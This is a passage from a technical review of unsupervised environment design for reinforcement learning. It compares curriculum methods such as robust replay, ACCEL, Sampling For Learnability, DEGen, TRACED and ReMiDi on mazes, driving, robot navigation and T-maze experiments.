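|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 20% | 0% | 40% | 341 |
| Minimax | 0% | 0% | 0% | |
| PAIRED | 30% | 0% | 20% | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 10% | 20% | 40% | 293 |
| Original replay | 30% | 30% | 50% | 408 |
| Robust replay | 50% | 60% | 60% | 534 |
| Robust replay, 500 million steps | 70% | 50% | 70% | |

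(The printed averages for the circuits differ slightly from the averages of the 20 separate scores, which are 26 for PAIRED and 531 for robust replay.)

Robust replay did best in both settings. On the circuits, its lead over the original version was highly significant, even though it updated the student half as many times. In the mazes, the two versions' averages of 50% and 60% after 250 million steps were not significantly different. The difference became significant when robust replay trained for twice as long, which gave both versions the same number of updates.

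The researchers chose their maze settings partly by performance on three of the eight test mazes, including the two in the table. On the other five, agents trained with robust replay succeeded in about 62% of attempts, compared with 48% for the original replay method, 38% for random levels and 12% for PAIRED, so the way the settings were chosen doesn't explain the ranking.

As expected, the mazes that the program selected had longer and longer routes, although the generator kept producing mazes of the same average difficulty. PAIRED's teacher took many more updates to build mazes with routes that long. Students trained with robust replay learned to find goals by roughly following the walls.

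For comparison with the driving results, the researchers tested AttentionAgent, a published agent that had trained for more than 400 times as many steps. It averaged 477 on the circuits. They had only one trained copy, so the comparison with 534 is rough.

Adding replay to PAIRED, a combination called REPAIRED, doubled its success in the mazes and recovered much of the performance lost in its collapse on racetracks. Students trained with REPAIRED still drove worse than students trained on random tracks. Replay can only select from the levels the generator produces, and PAIRED's teacher apparently produced a poorer selection than random generation did.

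Some of PAIRED's original advantage in the mazes also came from how Dennis and colleagues set up the comparison. According to Jiang and colleagues, the random mazes in the 2020 experiments had up to 25 walls, while PAIRED could place 50. When both had 50, students trained on random mazes did better than those trained with PAIRED, because random mazes with that many walls contain enough corridors and dead ends to be good practice. After 500 million steps, random training and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze, so the main comparison uses 25 walls.

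### ACCEL: editing the levels that score well

When replay finds that a random maze is good practice, the next new maze is no more likely to resemble it than before. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds one step to robust replay. After the student has trained on a replayed level, the program makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing walls, and has the student try the result without training on it. If the edited level scores high enough, it enters the buffer, and the program may later replay and edit it too.

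The generator can then be very simple. In the mazes, ACCEL started with empty rooms and reached complicated layouts through edits alone. ACCEL uses positive value loss instead of POET's hand-set score limits, and it trains a single student, whereas POET trains one robot per course.

Editing relies on the assumption that small changes to a level usually change its regret only a little. Adding a single wall can break that assumption by sealing off the goal, but the student then fails the maze, which gets a low score. Edits can also produce useful variety. In one example, three edits of the same maze look much alike from the starting point but require setting off in different directions, so the student has to explore.

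Parker-Holder and colleagues trained maze students for 20,000 updates. The methods that needed random mazes used ones with up to 60 walls. The researchers then tested the students on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, where an attempt can last over 5,000 steps. ACCEL students solved 53% of these mazes and random replay students solved 25%, while every other method failed.

The difference was larger on BipedalWalker. Eight numbers describe each course, and many combinations produce courses too hard to be useful. ACCEL students reached nearly 75% of the best possible return over five kinds of test course, almost three times the return of robust replay students. The researchers suspect that students facing too many hard courses learned to stand still, as some robots had in the POET experiments.

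In a version with five numbers per course and ten runs per method, they also compared ACCEL with ALP-GMM, an older method that picks settings where the student's return is changing fastest:

| Test course | Robust replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Standard hard course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extremely challenging courses | 1% | 2% | 12% |

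The courses in the last row combine high stumps, wide pits and rough ground, as defined by thresholds from the POET paper. ACCEL's buffer contained more and more of these courses as training went on, although no part of its score rewards large obstacles. ACCEL used less than 0.5% as many simulator steps as POET. On six courses that POET's specialised robots had solved, 9 of the 10 ACCEL students succeeded at least once in 100 attempts at each. That is a low success rate, but each POET robot had to master only one course, and the ACCEL students faced new random variations of these six.

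ACCEL changes replay in two ways, by editing levels and by starting from simple ones. Parker-Holder and colleagues separated the two effects by editing random levels instead of simple ones. Editing helped by itself, but the simple start mattered more on BipedalWalker, which weakens the case that editing was the main cause of the improvement there. Relying on a simple start also limits where the method will work, because an easy level isn't always simple to describe. In hide-and-seek, they note, an agent may find a more elaborate level easier.

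### When solvable levels are rare

A selector can only replay levels that the generator has sampled. If one random level in a hundred is useful, the student has to try about a hundred new levels to find one. If only one in a million is useful, the search is impractical. The share of useful levels usually falls as a simulator gets more free parameters, because more of them have to be set well at once. It also falls as the student improves, since fewer random levels are hard enough to teach it anything.

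*Beyond Fixed Tasks* tested this in 2025 by generating tasks as well as levels. Its method, ATLAS, pairs a level of one to six rooms on a grid with a task of up to five stages, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". The student receives a reward only for finishing the whole task. A pair is unsolvable if the task involves an object that is missing from the level or out of reach. When the program drew tasks and levels separately, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable.

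Students trained on these random pairs solved almost nothing. Robust replay and ACCEL, applied to whole pairs, did far better on 150 hand-designed test problems. The share of solvable pairs in their buffers rose steadily to nearly 100%, although neither method could check solvability directly. An unsolvable pair never yields a reward, so its score falls to zero and other pairs displace it.

The researchers then drew each task using only objects present in its level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Random training then solved about 92% of the test problems, as many as robust replay and ACCEL, which improved by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Selection therefore made up for nearly all the harm from unsolvable pairs, but helped little once most pairs were solvable. With more complicated tasks that could branch, robust replay did slightly worse than random training when most pairs were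 solvable.

A selector could work with only 2.7% of pairs solvable, probably in part because some of those pairs were easy. Single-stage tasks were solvable more often than long ones, and a beginner can complete some single-stage tasks by accident. Each success gives the selector a level with a nonzero score. If a beginner could solve none of the random levels, every score would soon be zero and the ranking would be meaningless.

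Editing can get around this when the designer can supply a trivial starting point. A version of ACCEL that began with one room, one object and a single-stage task did about as well on the hand-designed problems as the versions that sampled the full range. But the edits had to be large. Making one change at a time, instead of the default 7 to 10, reduced performance by about 40%. After a single change, a task often refers to an object that the level lacks, so the level may have to change to match in the same step.

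Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, may be harder for random sampling. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* used 9 by 9 levels with 15 walls and up to 10 boxes, where a single unreachable box or target makes the level impossible. Most random levels were impossible, and many of the solvable ones were probably difficult, so an agent early in training had few easy levels to learn from. Results varied widely between methods. Among those that replay levels, MaxMC worked better than the paper's new score, by a wide margin with ACCEL.

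## Robot navigation and locked doors: scores that pick levels already solved

Replay methods rank levels by scores that approximate regret. Early papers judged these scores mainly by how well the trained students did on new levels. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores directly with how often the student solved each level, and found that replay methods spend much of their training on levels the student has already mastered.

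### The JaxNav test

JaxNav is a simulator in which a wheeled robot half a metre wide has to reach a goal on an 11 by 11 metre map. One-metre blocks of wall fill up to 60% of the map. The robot senses obstacles up to 6 metres away with a simulated laser scanner and knows its own speed and the direction of the goal, but it has no view from above. It earns 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. It also gets small rewards for moving closer to the goal and small penalties for passing close to walls and for each step.

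Rutherford and colleagues ran their best student trained by prioritized level replay on random levels and selected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate. Without the bins, few levels would have been of medium difficulty, because a trained student solves most random levels every time. They then ran the student on all 2,500 levels again, in ten parallel copies, and calculated MaxMC and positive value loss for each level. Both scores depend on the student's predictions of its return.

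MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate, but not with a measure, described below, of how much the student could still learn from a level. Positive value loss correlated weakly with that measure, but it varied so much that many fully solved levels scored as high as half-solved ones. On a solvable level, more success means less regret, so a score that rises with the success rate favours the wrong levels.

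The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the scores correlate with success rate and not with regret. The experiment only partly supports this, because it didn't compute regret directly and the correlation for MaxMC was slight. The levels that each method stored for replay are better evidence. The table shows how often the student solved them, averaged over training.

| Levels | Average success rate | Median success rate |
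|---|---|---|
| Replay with positive value loss | 85% | 96% |
| Replay with MaxMC | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% |
| Random levels, with a different student | 69% | 99% |

Some of the difference between the stored and random levels is a benefit of replay, which removes most of the unsolvable levels. But the student solves most of the remaining levels almost every time, so they are useless because they are trivial.

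Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value predictions. A robot that senses only nearby walls often can't tell whether the way ahead is a dead end, so its predictions stay noisy even on levels it has mastered. Suppose it always gets a reward of 0.9 on a level, but its predictions along the way average 0.8. MaxMC gives the level a score of 0.1, and more practice may not lower it. A hard level that the robot has never solved, and where it predicts no reward, scores 0 and so ranks below the mastered one.

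### Learnability

Their alternative score ignores the value function and uses only the student's success rate p:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

| Success rate p | Learnability | Failure rate 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula can be read as the chance of a success to learn from, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p. It is also the variance of an outcome that is either 1 or 0, so it measures how inconsistent the student is. The formula comes from Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the level with the highest value gives the largest expected improvement at each step. The teacher in the web-form experiments was in effect rewarded for the same quantity when roles were flexible and the two agents were equally good.

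The formula gives both unsolvable and trivial levels a score of zero without needing an estimate of the best achievable return. But a solvable level that the student never solves also scores zero. The formula also requires a clear distinction between success and failure, and a deterministic simulator. If a coin flip decided whether the goal could be reached, even a perfect student would succeed only half the time, and the level would keep the maximum score forever.

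Monette and colleagues extended learnability to tasks with graded returns. They started from the standard deviation of the student's returns on a level. In several simulators this was also high on levels where the student did very badly, so they multiplied it by a bell curve centred on the average return across all stored levels. In Craftax, a complex game of exploration and survival, students trained with this score did better than those trained by replay with MaxMC.

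### Sampling For Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues built a training method around the score, called Sampling For Learnability. With its default settings, it repeats these steps:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the student on each of them for 2,000 steps without training it, and record its success rate.
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
4. Train for 50 rounds. In each round, the student plays 256 levels, half of them from the kept set and half of them new random ones.

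In JaxNav, the researchers kept 100 levels and trained only on those. The levels that the method chose averaged a 59% success rate and a learnability of 0.22, compared with a learnability of 0.01 or 0.02 for the levels stored by the older methods.

The trial runs in step 2 add up to 10 million simulator steps per cycle, more than the 6.6 million steps of JaxNav training that follow. They are fast here because a graphics processor can run thousands of copies of the simulator at once, and because the program doesn't update the student's weights during them. A full JaxNav run with this method took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary replay and 84 for robust replay. With four robots on each map, it took 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. The method would be much less attractive with a simulator that can't run in parallel.

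### Testing students on their worst levels

UED researchers usually test students on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary and don't test the main promise of the field, which is that students can cope with the worst solvable cases. Their own test uses conditional value at risk, a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are on average:

1. Generate 10,000 random solvable levels.
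2. Run the student ten times on each.
3. Pick the share of levels, such as 1%, on which it did worst.
4. Run it again on those levels and report the new success rate.

The second run corrects for bad luck. A student that solved every level half the time would fail all ten attempts on about 10 of the 10,000 levels by chance, and without new attempts those levels would look impossible for it. Each student faces its own worst levels, which may differ from another student's.

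Rutherford and colleagues compared Sampling For Learnability with random levels and replay in four settings, and with ACCEL in the first three:

- **One robot in JaxNav.** All methods had similar success over the full set of levels, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst ones, for a wide range of shares.
- **Four robots in JaxNav.** Sampling For Learnability was clearly ahead on random maps and on hand-designed maps with up to ten robots. The older UED methods didn't even beat random levels here.
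- **Grid mazes.** Most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, but Sampling For Learnability was significantly better on the worst random ones. Its lead vanished when the test mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60.
- **XLand-Minigrid.** Each task in this grid world has its own goal and its own rules for how objects interact, drawn from a set of 3 million. Sampling For Learnability beat replay and random tasks with the same computing time.

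Sampling For Learnability differs from replay in both its training loop and its score, so the researchers also tested the methods with different scores. Replay and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and Sampling For Learnability got worse when it used positive value loss. The score therefore accounts for at least part of the gain.

A further experiment tested whether the benefit comes only from discarding levels with success rates of 0 and 1. Treating all remaining levels as equally good still beat the older methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, but by less than learnability did. Moving the peak of the learnability curve from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked best in JaxNav, and moving it to 0.99 worked badly.

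### The oracle test

The older scores may have done poorly because regret is a poor guide to training, or because they estimate it badly. To find out, Rutherford and colleagues ran Sampling For Learnability with 1 − p in place of learnability, on solvable levels only. The best success rate on a solvable level is 1, so 1 − p is the student's regret if only success counts. In single-robot JaxNav, this variant was the only method to match the original on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones.

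Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score performed poorly. The table shows why.

| Level | Success rate p | 1 − p | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sealed level gets the highest possible score, although its regret is zero. Ranking levels by 1 − p ranks them by how badly the student does, as a minimax teacher does. On solvable levels alone, the minimax and regret objectives agree.

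The oracle result therefore supports minimax with a perfect solvability filter as much as it supports regret, because the solvability check supplied all the information that distinguishes the two. A program can easily check solvability on a map with one robot by searching for a route, but Rutherford and colleagues left the oracle out of the four-robot experiments because they couldn't easily measure regret there.

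JaxNav may also suit this score unusually well. Unlike a student in the grid maze, a robot that fails to reach the goal still gets small rewards for moving closer, so it can learn something from a level it has never solved.

The researchers also tried a score that resembles 1 − p but is zero when the student has never solved the level, so it requires no solvability check. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

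### Mazes with a key and a locked door

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, by Mead and colleagues (January 2026), showed that learnability has a weakness too. They added one key and one locked door to the grid maze. The student picks up the key by walking over it and can then open the door. Only reaching the goal earns a reward.

In most random mazes of this kind, the student can go around the door and ignore the key. In a small share of mazes, the door blocks the only route to the goal, and these mazes are the hardest to learn. A method that fails to find them will train a student that can navigate but can't use a key, and all eight test mazes required the key.

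PAIRED did extremely badly here because the antagonist trains on the same levels as the student and is just as unlikely to learn to use the key.

### Maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues argue that the older scores rely on the wrong signs of difficulty. Positive value loss is high when an attempt goes better than the student predicted, but attempts at hard levels tend to go worse. MaxMC requires at least one very good attempt, which is unlikely on a hard level. Their replacement, maximised negative advantage, detects moments when the student's prospects were good and then got worse.

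It starts from a lower bound on regret. Suppose an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. In a deterministic simulator, the student could repeat its first k actions, which would take it to s_k again, and then follow its usual policy. That plan would earn the rewards collected on the way plus V(s_k), the value of that state. The best achievable return is at least as high as the best plan of this kind. Ignoring discounting,

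regret ≥ max over k of [r₀ + … + r_{k−1} + V(s_k)] − V(s₀)

This holds if V is the true value function, but a network's predictions are sometimes too high, and a single overestimate can inflate the maximum. The method therefore also uses shorter stretches, where the maximum is taken over fewer predictions. For each stretch of n steps, it takes the highest value in the stretch and subtracts the value at its end, counting any rewards collected on the way. The score averages these differences over the different values of n, and then over all steps of the attempt.

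In an invented three-step attempt that ends in failure, the predictions are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. Every prediction was too high, so positive value loss is zero. The highest values from each step to the end of the attempt are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Because the final value is 0, maximised negative advantage, using only the longest look-ahead, is the average of these three, about 0.63. The student seemed close to the goal but failed to reach it, which suggests the level is worth practising.

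A sealed maze can produce the same pattern if the student predicts success there, so the formula alone would give high scores to misleading unsolvable levels. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. They note that the older scores also tend to be low on unsolvable levels, but only because those scores are higher on levels with a high success rate.

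The new score still depends on the student's value predictions, which Rutherford and colleagues blamed for the failures in JaxNav. It treats errors in those predictions differently but doesn't remove them.

### Hard levels that count as unsolvable

Giving never-solved levels a score of zero also discards levels that are hard but solvable. If a student has a 5% chance of solving a level, it fails ten attempts in a row 60% of the time. If its chance is 1%, it fails all ten 90% of the time.

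This matters most for a new skill. Every maze that requires the key scores zero until the student first gets through a locked door. That first success has to come by luck, probably in a maze where the key lies on the way to the door.

After one success, however, the level regains its full score. Learnability rises much more slowly. At a success rate of 1%, it is 0.0099, about 4% of its maximum, so a level the student has just begun to solve ranks far below one it solves half the time. This difference probably helps the new score in the key mazes, where the rarely solved levels are the ones that matter.

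The results in Sokoban, where most random levels are impossible, suggest that the rule has limits. Sampling For Learnability solved 2% of test attempts, and random levels gave 0%. Replay solved 36% with either MaxMC or the new score, while ACCEL solved 51% with MaxMC but 21% with the new score. Both scores are zero or lower on never-solved levels, so the rule alone can't explain the difference. Mead and colleagues suggest that favouring difficult levels is less useful when most of the levels left after removing unsolved ones are already difficult.

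### DEGen: building the level as the student explores

To avoid relying on random levels, Mead and colleagues went back to a trained teacher. Unlike PAIRED's teacher, the one in DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation) builds the maze during the attempt:

1. The student starts at a random place in an empty, undefined grid.
2. The teacher fills in every undefined tile within the student's 5 by 5 view, choosing between wall, floor, goal, key and door. It can place only one goal, one key and one door.
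3. The student takes an action, which may bring new tiles into view.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the attempt ends.
5. Each of the teacher's choices earns the part of the score that arose between that choice and the next one.

The teacher thus gets many small rewards, each soon after the choice that produced it. It also builds only the tiles the student sees, so the reward for one wall doesn't depend on irrelevant walls elsewhere. Because the student acts partly at random, the same teacher produces more varied mazes. A teacher that never placed a goal would get no reward, since levels that are never solved score zero.

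The table shows the share of test attempts in which students succeeded, averaged over eight runs per method. Sizes are the side lengths of the training mazes, in tiles.

| Method and score | Ordinary mazes, size 13 | Key mazes, size 13 | Key mazes, size 17 | Key mazes, size 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | | |
| Replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | | |
| Replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | | |
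| Replay, new score | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | | |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | | |
| ACCEL, new score | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| Sampling For Learnability | 88% | 68% | | |
| Teacher that builds the whole maze first, new score | 34% | 8% | | |
| DEGen, new score | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |

In the key mazes, replay with either older score did worse than training on random levels, presumably because it steered the student away from the few mazes that needed the key. The new score raised replay's performance from 29% to 84% without changing how the levels were generated.

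Learnability did better than replay with the older scores but much worse than every method that used the new score, except the teacher that built the whole maze first. Mead and colleagues think the final outcome of an attempt carries too little information in this task. A maze that the student solves half the time gets the maximum learnability score whether or not it requires the key. They tested learnability only at size 13, so its performance in larger key mazes is unknown.

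DEGen has a large lead only in mazes of size 21. It is slightly ahead of ACCEL at size 13 and level with replay at size 17. Random mazes of size 21 probably require the key less often, so replay and ACCEL have fewer useful levels to find. Students trained at the two larger sizes also had half as many updates as those at size 13, which may account for some of the drop in performance.

Every method in the comparison gets the same number of student updates, but DEGen takes 26 hours to run, about four times as long as replay (7 hours) and ACCEL (6 hours). With equal computing time, replay could have trained the student for almost four times as many updates. That might have closed the small gaps at sizes 13 and 17, but it seems less likely to have closed the gap of 37 percentage points at size 21.

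DEGen also shows that a score can be good enough for selecting levels but not for training a teacher. With positive value loss or MaxMC as its reward, DEGen did no better than random levels and usually did worse. A selector only picks the highest-scoring levels from a randomly generated set, whereas a trained teacher searches for any level that raises the score, including levels whose high scores are errors.

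The method needs a simple link between the level's parameters and what the student sees. In a grid, the program can compute exactly which tiles are in view. For a robot with a camera, Mead and colleagues suggest training a model that generates the observations directly.

### TRACED: adding prediction errors

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, used ACCEL's loop and kept positive value loss in the score, but added two terms they thought it lacked. For the first, a separate network learns to predict the student's next observation, and its average error on a level counts towards that level's difficulty. The second, co-learnability, measures how far the difficulty of the levels replayed in the next round fell after the student trained on a given level. A level therefore ranks high if it is hard or if practising it seems to help on other levels.

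On 12 test mazes, students trained with TRACED succeeded in 66% of attempts after 10,000 updates. Students trained with ACCEL succeeded in 54% after the same number of updates and 60% after twice as many. In a separate comparison, removing co-learnability lowered TRACED's result from 70% to 65%, and removing the prediction error lowered it to 40%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction error.

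Cho and colleagues also try to prove that this term approximates regret more closely, but their proof has a gap. They derive an upper limit on how much errors in the prediction network can distort the value of what comes next, then subtract a term of that size as if the distortion always reached the limit. If the network mispredicted details irrelevant to the route, the score would rise but regret would not change. The term may work for another reason, such as steering the student towards unfamiliar levels. In simulators with random events, some prediction error never goes away, and they acknowledge that the signal becomes noisy there.

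In JaxNav with four robots, TRACED did about as well as Sampling For Learnability, even though TRACED doesn't measure success rates. The comparison used three runs per method and a fifth of the original training length, so it can't show which method would do better in a full run.

### Is regret the wrong target, or only badly estimated?

Rutherford and colleagues' oracle result suggests that the problem lies in the estimates. Monette and colleagues tested this more cleanly in ordinary mazes, where they could compute exact regret. Sealed mazes have zero regret, so the researchers needed no separate filter. Students trained with exact regret and the researchers' own way of adjusting level probabilities did much better on their worst mazes than students trained by any other method compared, including Sampling For Learnability.

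Regret also has theoretical support. Monette and colleagues' convergence proof covers only scores for which the teacher's gain is the student's loss. It doesn't cover learnability, because the teacher and student can both gain. For example, if the student's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, its return rises and so does the teacher's payoff, from 0.09 to 0.25.

Other results suggest that the problem is the target itself. In XLand-Minigrid, Monette and colleagues' method improved greatly on earlier ones only when it used learnability. But the regret-based version had to use positive value loss as an estimate, because nobody could compute exact regret there, so this comparison doesn't show whether the target or the estimate was at fault.

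In the maze experiments, prioritized level replay did no better with exact regret as the score than with MaxMC. If poor estimates were the only problem, exact regret should have helped. How a method turns scores into a training schedule evidently matters too. Ranking by exact regret may put too many levels at the top that the student can't yet learn from. Regret can also stay high on levels where no amount of training would reduce it.

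For ordinary mazes, the evidence favours better estimates of regret, combined with a suitable way of choosing levels. For tasks like those in XLand-Minigrid, learnability is currently the safer choice. The two scores differ most on solvable levels that the student has never solved, where regret is highest and learnability is zero. The student has the most to gain on these levels, but without reward for partial progress, it can't start learning from them until it succeeds by chance.

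## T-mazes: regret that no training can remove

A teacher that used the exact regret of every level would avoid the errors of the scores described so far, but it could still be degenerate. Getting the best return on a level may require information that the student doesn't have. Levels that need different behaviour then look the same to the student, so no single policy can remove the regret on all of them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) study this irreducible regret in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

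### Two mazes that look the same

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a junction. In the example from Beukman and colleagues, the goal is on the left in one T-maze and on the right in the other, and the student can't see it. Turning toward the goal earns 1 and turning away from it earns −1. The simulator can also produce ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

Suppose the student turns left with probability p. The best return on either T-maze is 1, from a policy that always turns the correct way for that maze. The student's regret is therefore

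2(1 − p) when the goal is on the left

2p when the goal is on the right

The two regrets always add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the student turns each way half the time.

| Student | Regret, goal on left | Regret, goal on right | Regret on ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, solves all ordinary mazes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Guesses, solves all ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
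| Guesses, solves no ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both students that guess have minimax regret policies, although one of them can't solve a single ordinary maze.

Once the student guesses, its regret is 1 on a T-maze and at most 0.9 on an ordinary maze, so the teacher builds only T-mazes. It has to put the goal on the left and right equally often. If it favoured the left, the student would turn left more often, and regret on T-mazes with the goal on the right would rise above 1. With an even mix, the student scores 0 on average whatever it does. Neither side can gain by changing its policy, so this is an equilibrium, and the student never practises on ordinary mazes again. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It does harm when the student could still improve on the neglected levels and could tell them apart from the T-mazes.

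They think irreducible regret matters less while methods use poor estimates, and will matter more as the estimates improve. In the T-maze, however, the existing scores do not filter out irreducible regret. A student that guesses learns to predict a return of 0. Once it has earned 1 on a level by luck, MaxMC gives that level a score of 1, its true regret. The newer score from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* comes close to 1 after every wrong turn. Learnability also gives both T-mazes its maximum score, because the student succeeds half the time.

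### Why the success theorem does not apply

Dennis and colleagues' theorem for minimax regret assumes that one policy can succeed on every solvable level. Each of the two T-mazes is solvable, but no single policy reliably solves both.

These rewards also narrowly violate the theorem's condition on failures. Failures range from −1 to 0, a spread of 1, while the gap between the worst success and the best failure is only 0.9. But this violation doesn't cause the problem. If the T-mazes gave rewards of 1.2 and −0.8 instead, both conditions on rewards would hold. Guessing would then average 0.2, which is 1.0 below the best return, so the teacher would still build only T-mazes.

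*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) works out how much of the guarantee survives. It splits the student's expected regret on any mix of levels into two parts:

expected regret = shortfall from the best single policy for that mix + irreducible regret

Minimax regret training limits total regret, so its limit on the shortfall is looser on levels with little irreducible regret. The paper proves that the shortfall in use can be as large as the "irreducible regret gap", which is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the irreducible regret of the levels the student will meet. If those levels are all ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, the gap is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. The best possible return on these mazes is 0.9, so a student that solves none of them still meets the guarantee. As a remedy, the paper suggests a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues proposed.

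### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

In the refinement, the teacher and student play the regret game in rounds, starting with the ordinary game. After each round, the student's behaviour is frozen in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher chose. The next round uses only the remaining levels, and the student can change its behaviour only in situations that are not frozen. The rounds continue until the teacher has chosen every level.

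To state this formally, let a trajectory τ be the student's sequence of observations and actions so far, and let T(π, Θ′) be all the trajectories that can occur when policy π plays the levels in a set Θ′. The refined game under π and Θ′ has these rules:

- The teacher chooses levels outside Θ′, and its payoff is regret.
- The student can use any policy π′ for which π′(a | τ) = π(a | τ) whenever τ is in T(π, Θ′).

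Let π₁ be the student's policy and Λ₁ the teacher's probabilities over levels at an equilibrium of the ordinary game. For each later round i, πᵢ and Λᵢ are an equilibrium of the refined game under πᵢ₋₁ and the set of levels that earlier teachers chose with nonzero probability. Once every level has had nonzero probability in some round, the latest policy is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

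In round one of the example, the student settles on guessing at the junction. The teacher can then choose only ordinary mazes, where the highest regret is 0.9, so the student practises on those mazes until it can solve them.

The refinement theorem guarantees that each new policy πᵢ is still a minimax regret policy over all levels. Compared with πᵢ₋₁, it has the same regret on levels from earlier rounds, and its largest regret on the remaining levels is no higher. The proof relies on the student always being able to keep its old policy, so an equilibrium of the new game can't leave it worse off.

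The equilibrium reaches the lowest worst-case regret that the frozen behaviour allows, but "no higher" doesn't guarantee an improvement. The frozen behaviour can also perform badly in other mazes. If an ordinary maze starts with the same view as a T-maze, the student still has to guess there, even if guessing is a poor choice for that maze.

Beukman and colleagues also prove that the final policy is consistent with a "perfect Bayesian" one. In every situation it can reach, its actions are the best under some probabilities over levels, updated by Bayes' rule with each observation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these probabilities match how often the levels occur in the real world.

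### A bet that shows why the order matters

Beukman and colleagues use a bet to show that minimising worst-case regret afresh at every step, using only the levels that are still possible, can go badly wrong. The student is on level A or level B and receives a signal that is correct 99% of the time. It then has to bet $100 on which level it is on.

| Policy | Average gain on A | Average gain on B | Largest regret |
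|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet on A | 100 | −100 | 200 |
| Follow the signal | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Following the signal is best. But suppose the minimax-regret policy is recomputed after the signal arrives. Both levels are still possible, a wrong bet has a regret of 200 on either one, and minimax regret does not depend on how likely each level is. The recomputed policy is therefore to toss a coin, which raises the largest regret over the whole game from 2 to 100. The refinement avoids this by changing behaviour only in situations that earlier rounds never reach.

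### ReMiDi

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is a training method based on the refinement. The version that Beukman and colleagues tested builds on robust prioritized level replay:

1. Train the student by ordinary robust replay for a fixed number of iterations, 1,000 in the mazes.
2. Start a new buffer.
3. For each candidate level, repeat the student's actions on every level in the earlier buffers. Reject the candidate if its observations match those of an earlier level throughout the attempt.
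4. Train on the new buffer, but update the student only on the parts of each attempt that it could distinguish from earlier levels.
5. After another fixed number of iterations, go back to step 2, up to a set number of buffers.

Step 3 compares observations rather than layouts because two levels can have different walls and still play the same. In the maze experiment, the T-mazes had random outer boundaries, so a search for duplicate layouts would have found none.

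The theoretical algorithm trains a separate policy to equilibrium in each round and may need as many rounds as there are levels. The tested version uses one network and two to four buffers, with a fixed amount of training for each buffer. It never returns to earlier buffers, so the network is not guaranteed to keep its earlier behaviour.

### What the experiments found

Most experiments used exact regret, so poor estimates can't explain the failures. The simplest test had six levels, each lasting one step with two possible actions. When every level had its own observation, an ordinary regret teacher brought regret to zero on all of them.

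They then made the levels look alike in pairs, with the correct action reversed between the two levels of each pair. In one pair, the correct action earned 1 and the wrong one −1, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret was 1.0. In each of the other two pairs, the rewards were ±0.1 on one level and ±0.7 on the other, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret was 0.175. The ordinary teacher soon chose only the first pair, and the student stopped improving on the other two. ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on all three pairs.

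In the maze experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Robust replay trained almost exclusively on those and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to other levels and solved more of the test mazes. In a variant, half of the levels blanked out everything the student saw. Robust replay trained mostly on these "blindfold" levels and again did worse than ReMiDi, but its students still solved many test mazes, so a level with a lot of irreducible regret can teach something useful.

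A game with 64 levers, one of them correct, gave the clearest result. On half of the random levels, the student can see which lever is correct. A right choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1 when the answer is visible, and 10 and −10 when it is hidden. A student that guesses scores about −9.7 on average when the answer is hidden, so its regret is about 19.7, while regret on visible levels is never more than 2. On hidden levels, ReMiDi and robust replay both did about as well as chance, or 1 in 64. On visible levels, the student trained with ReMiDi was always correct, while the one trained with robust replay was in effect still guessing.

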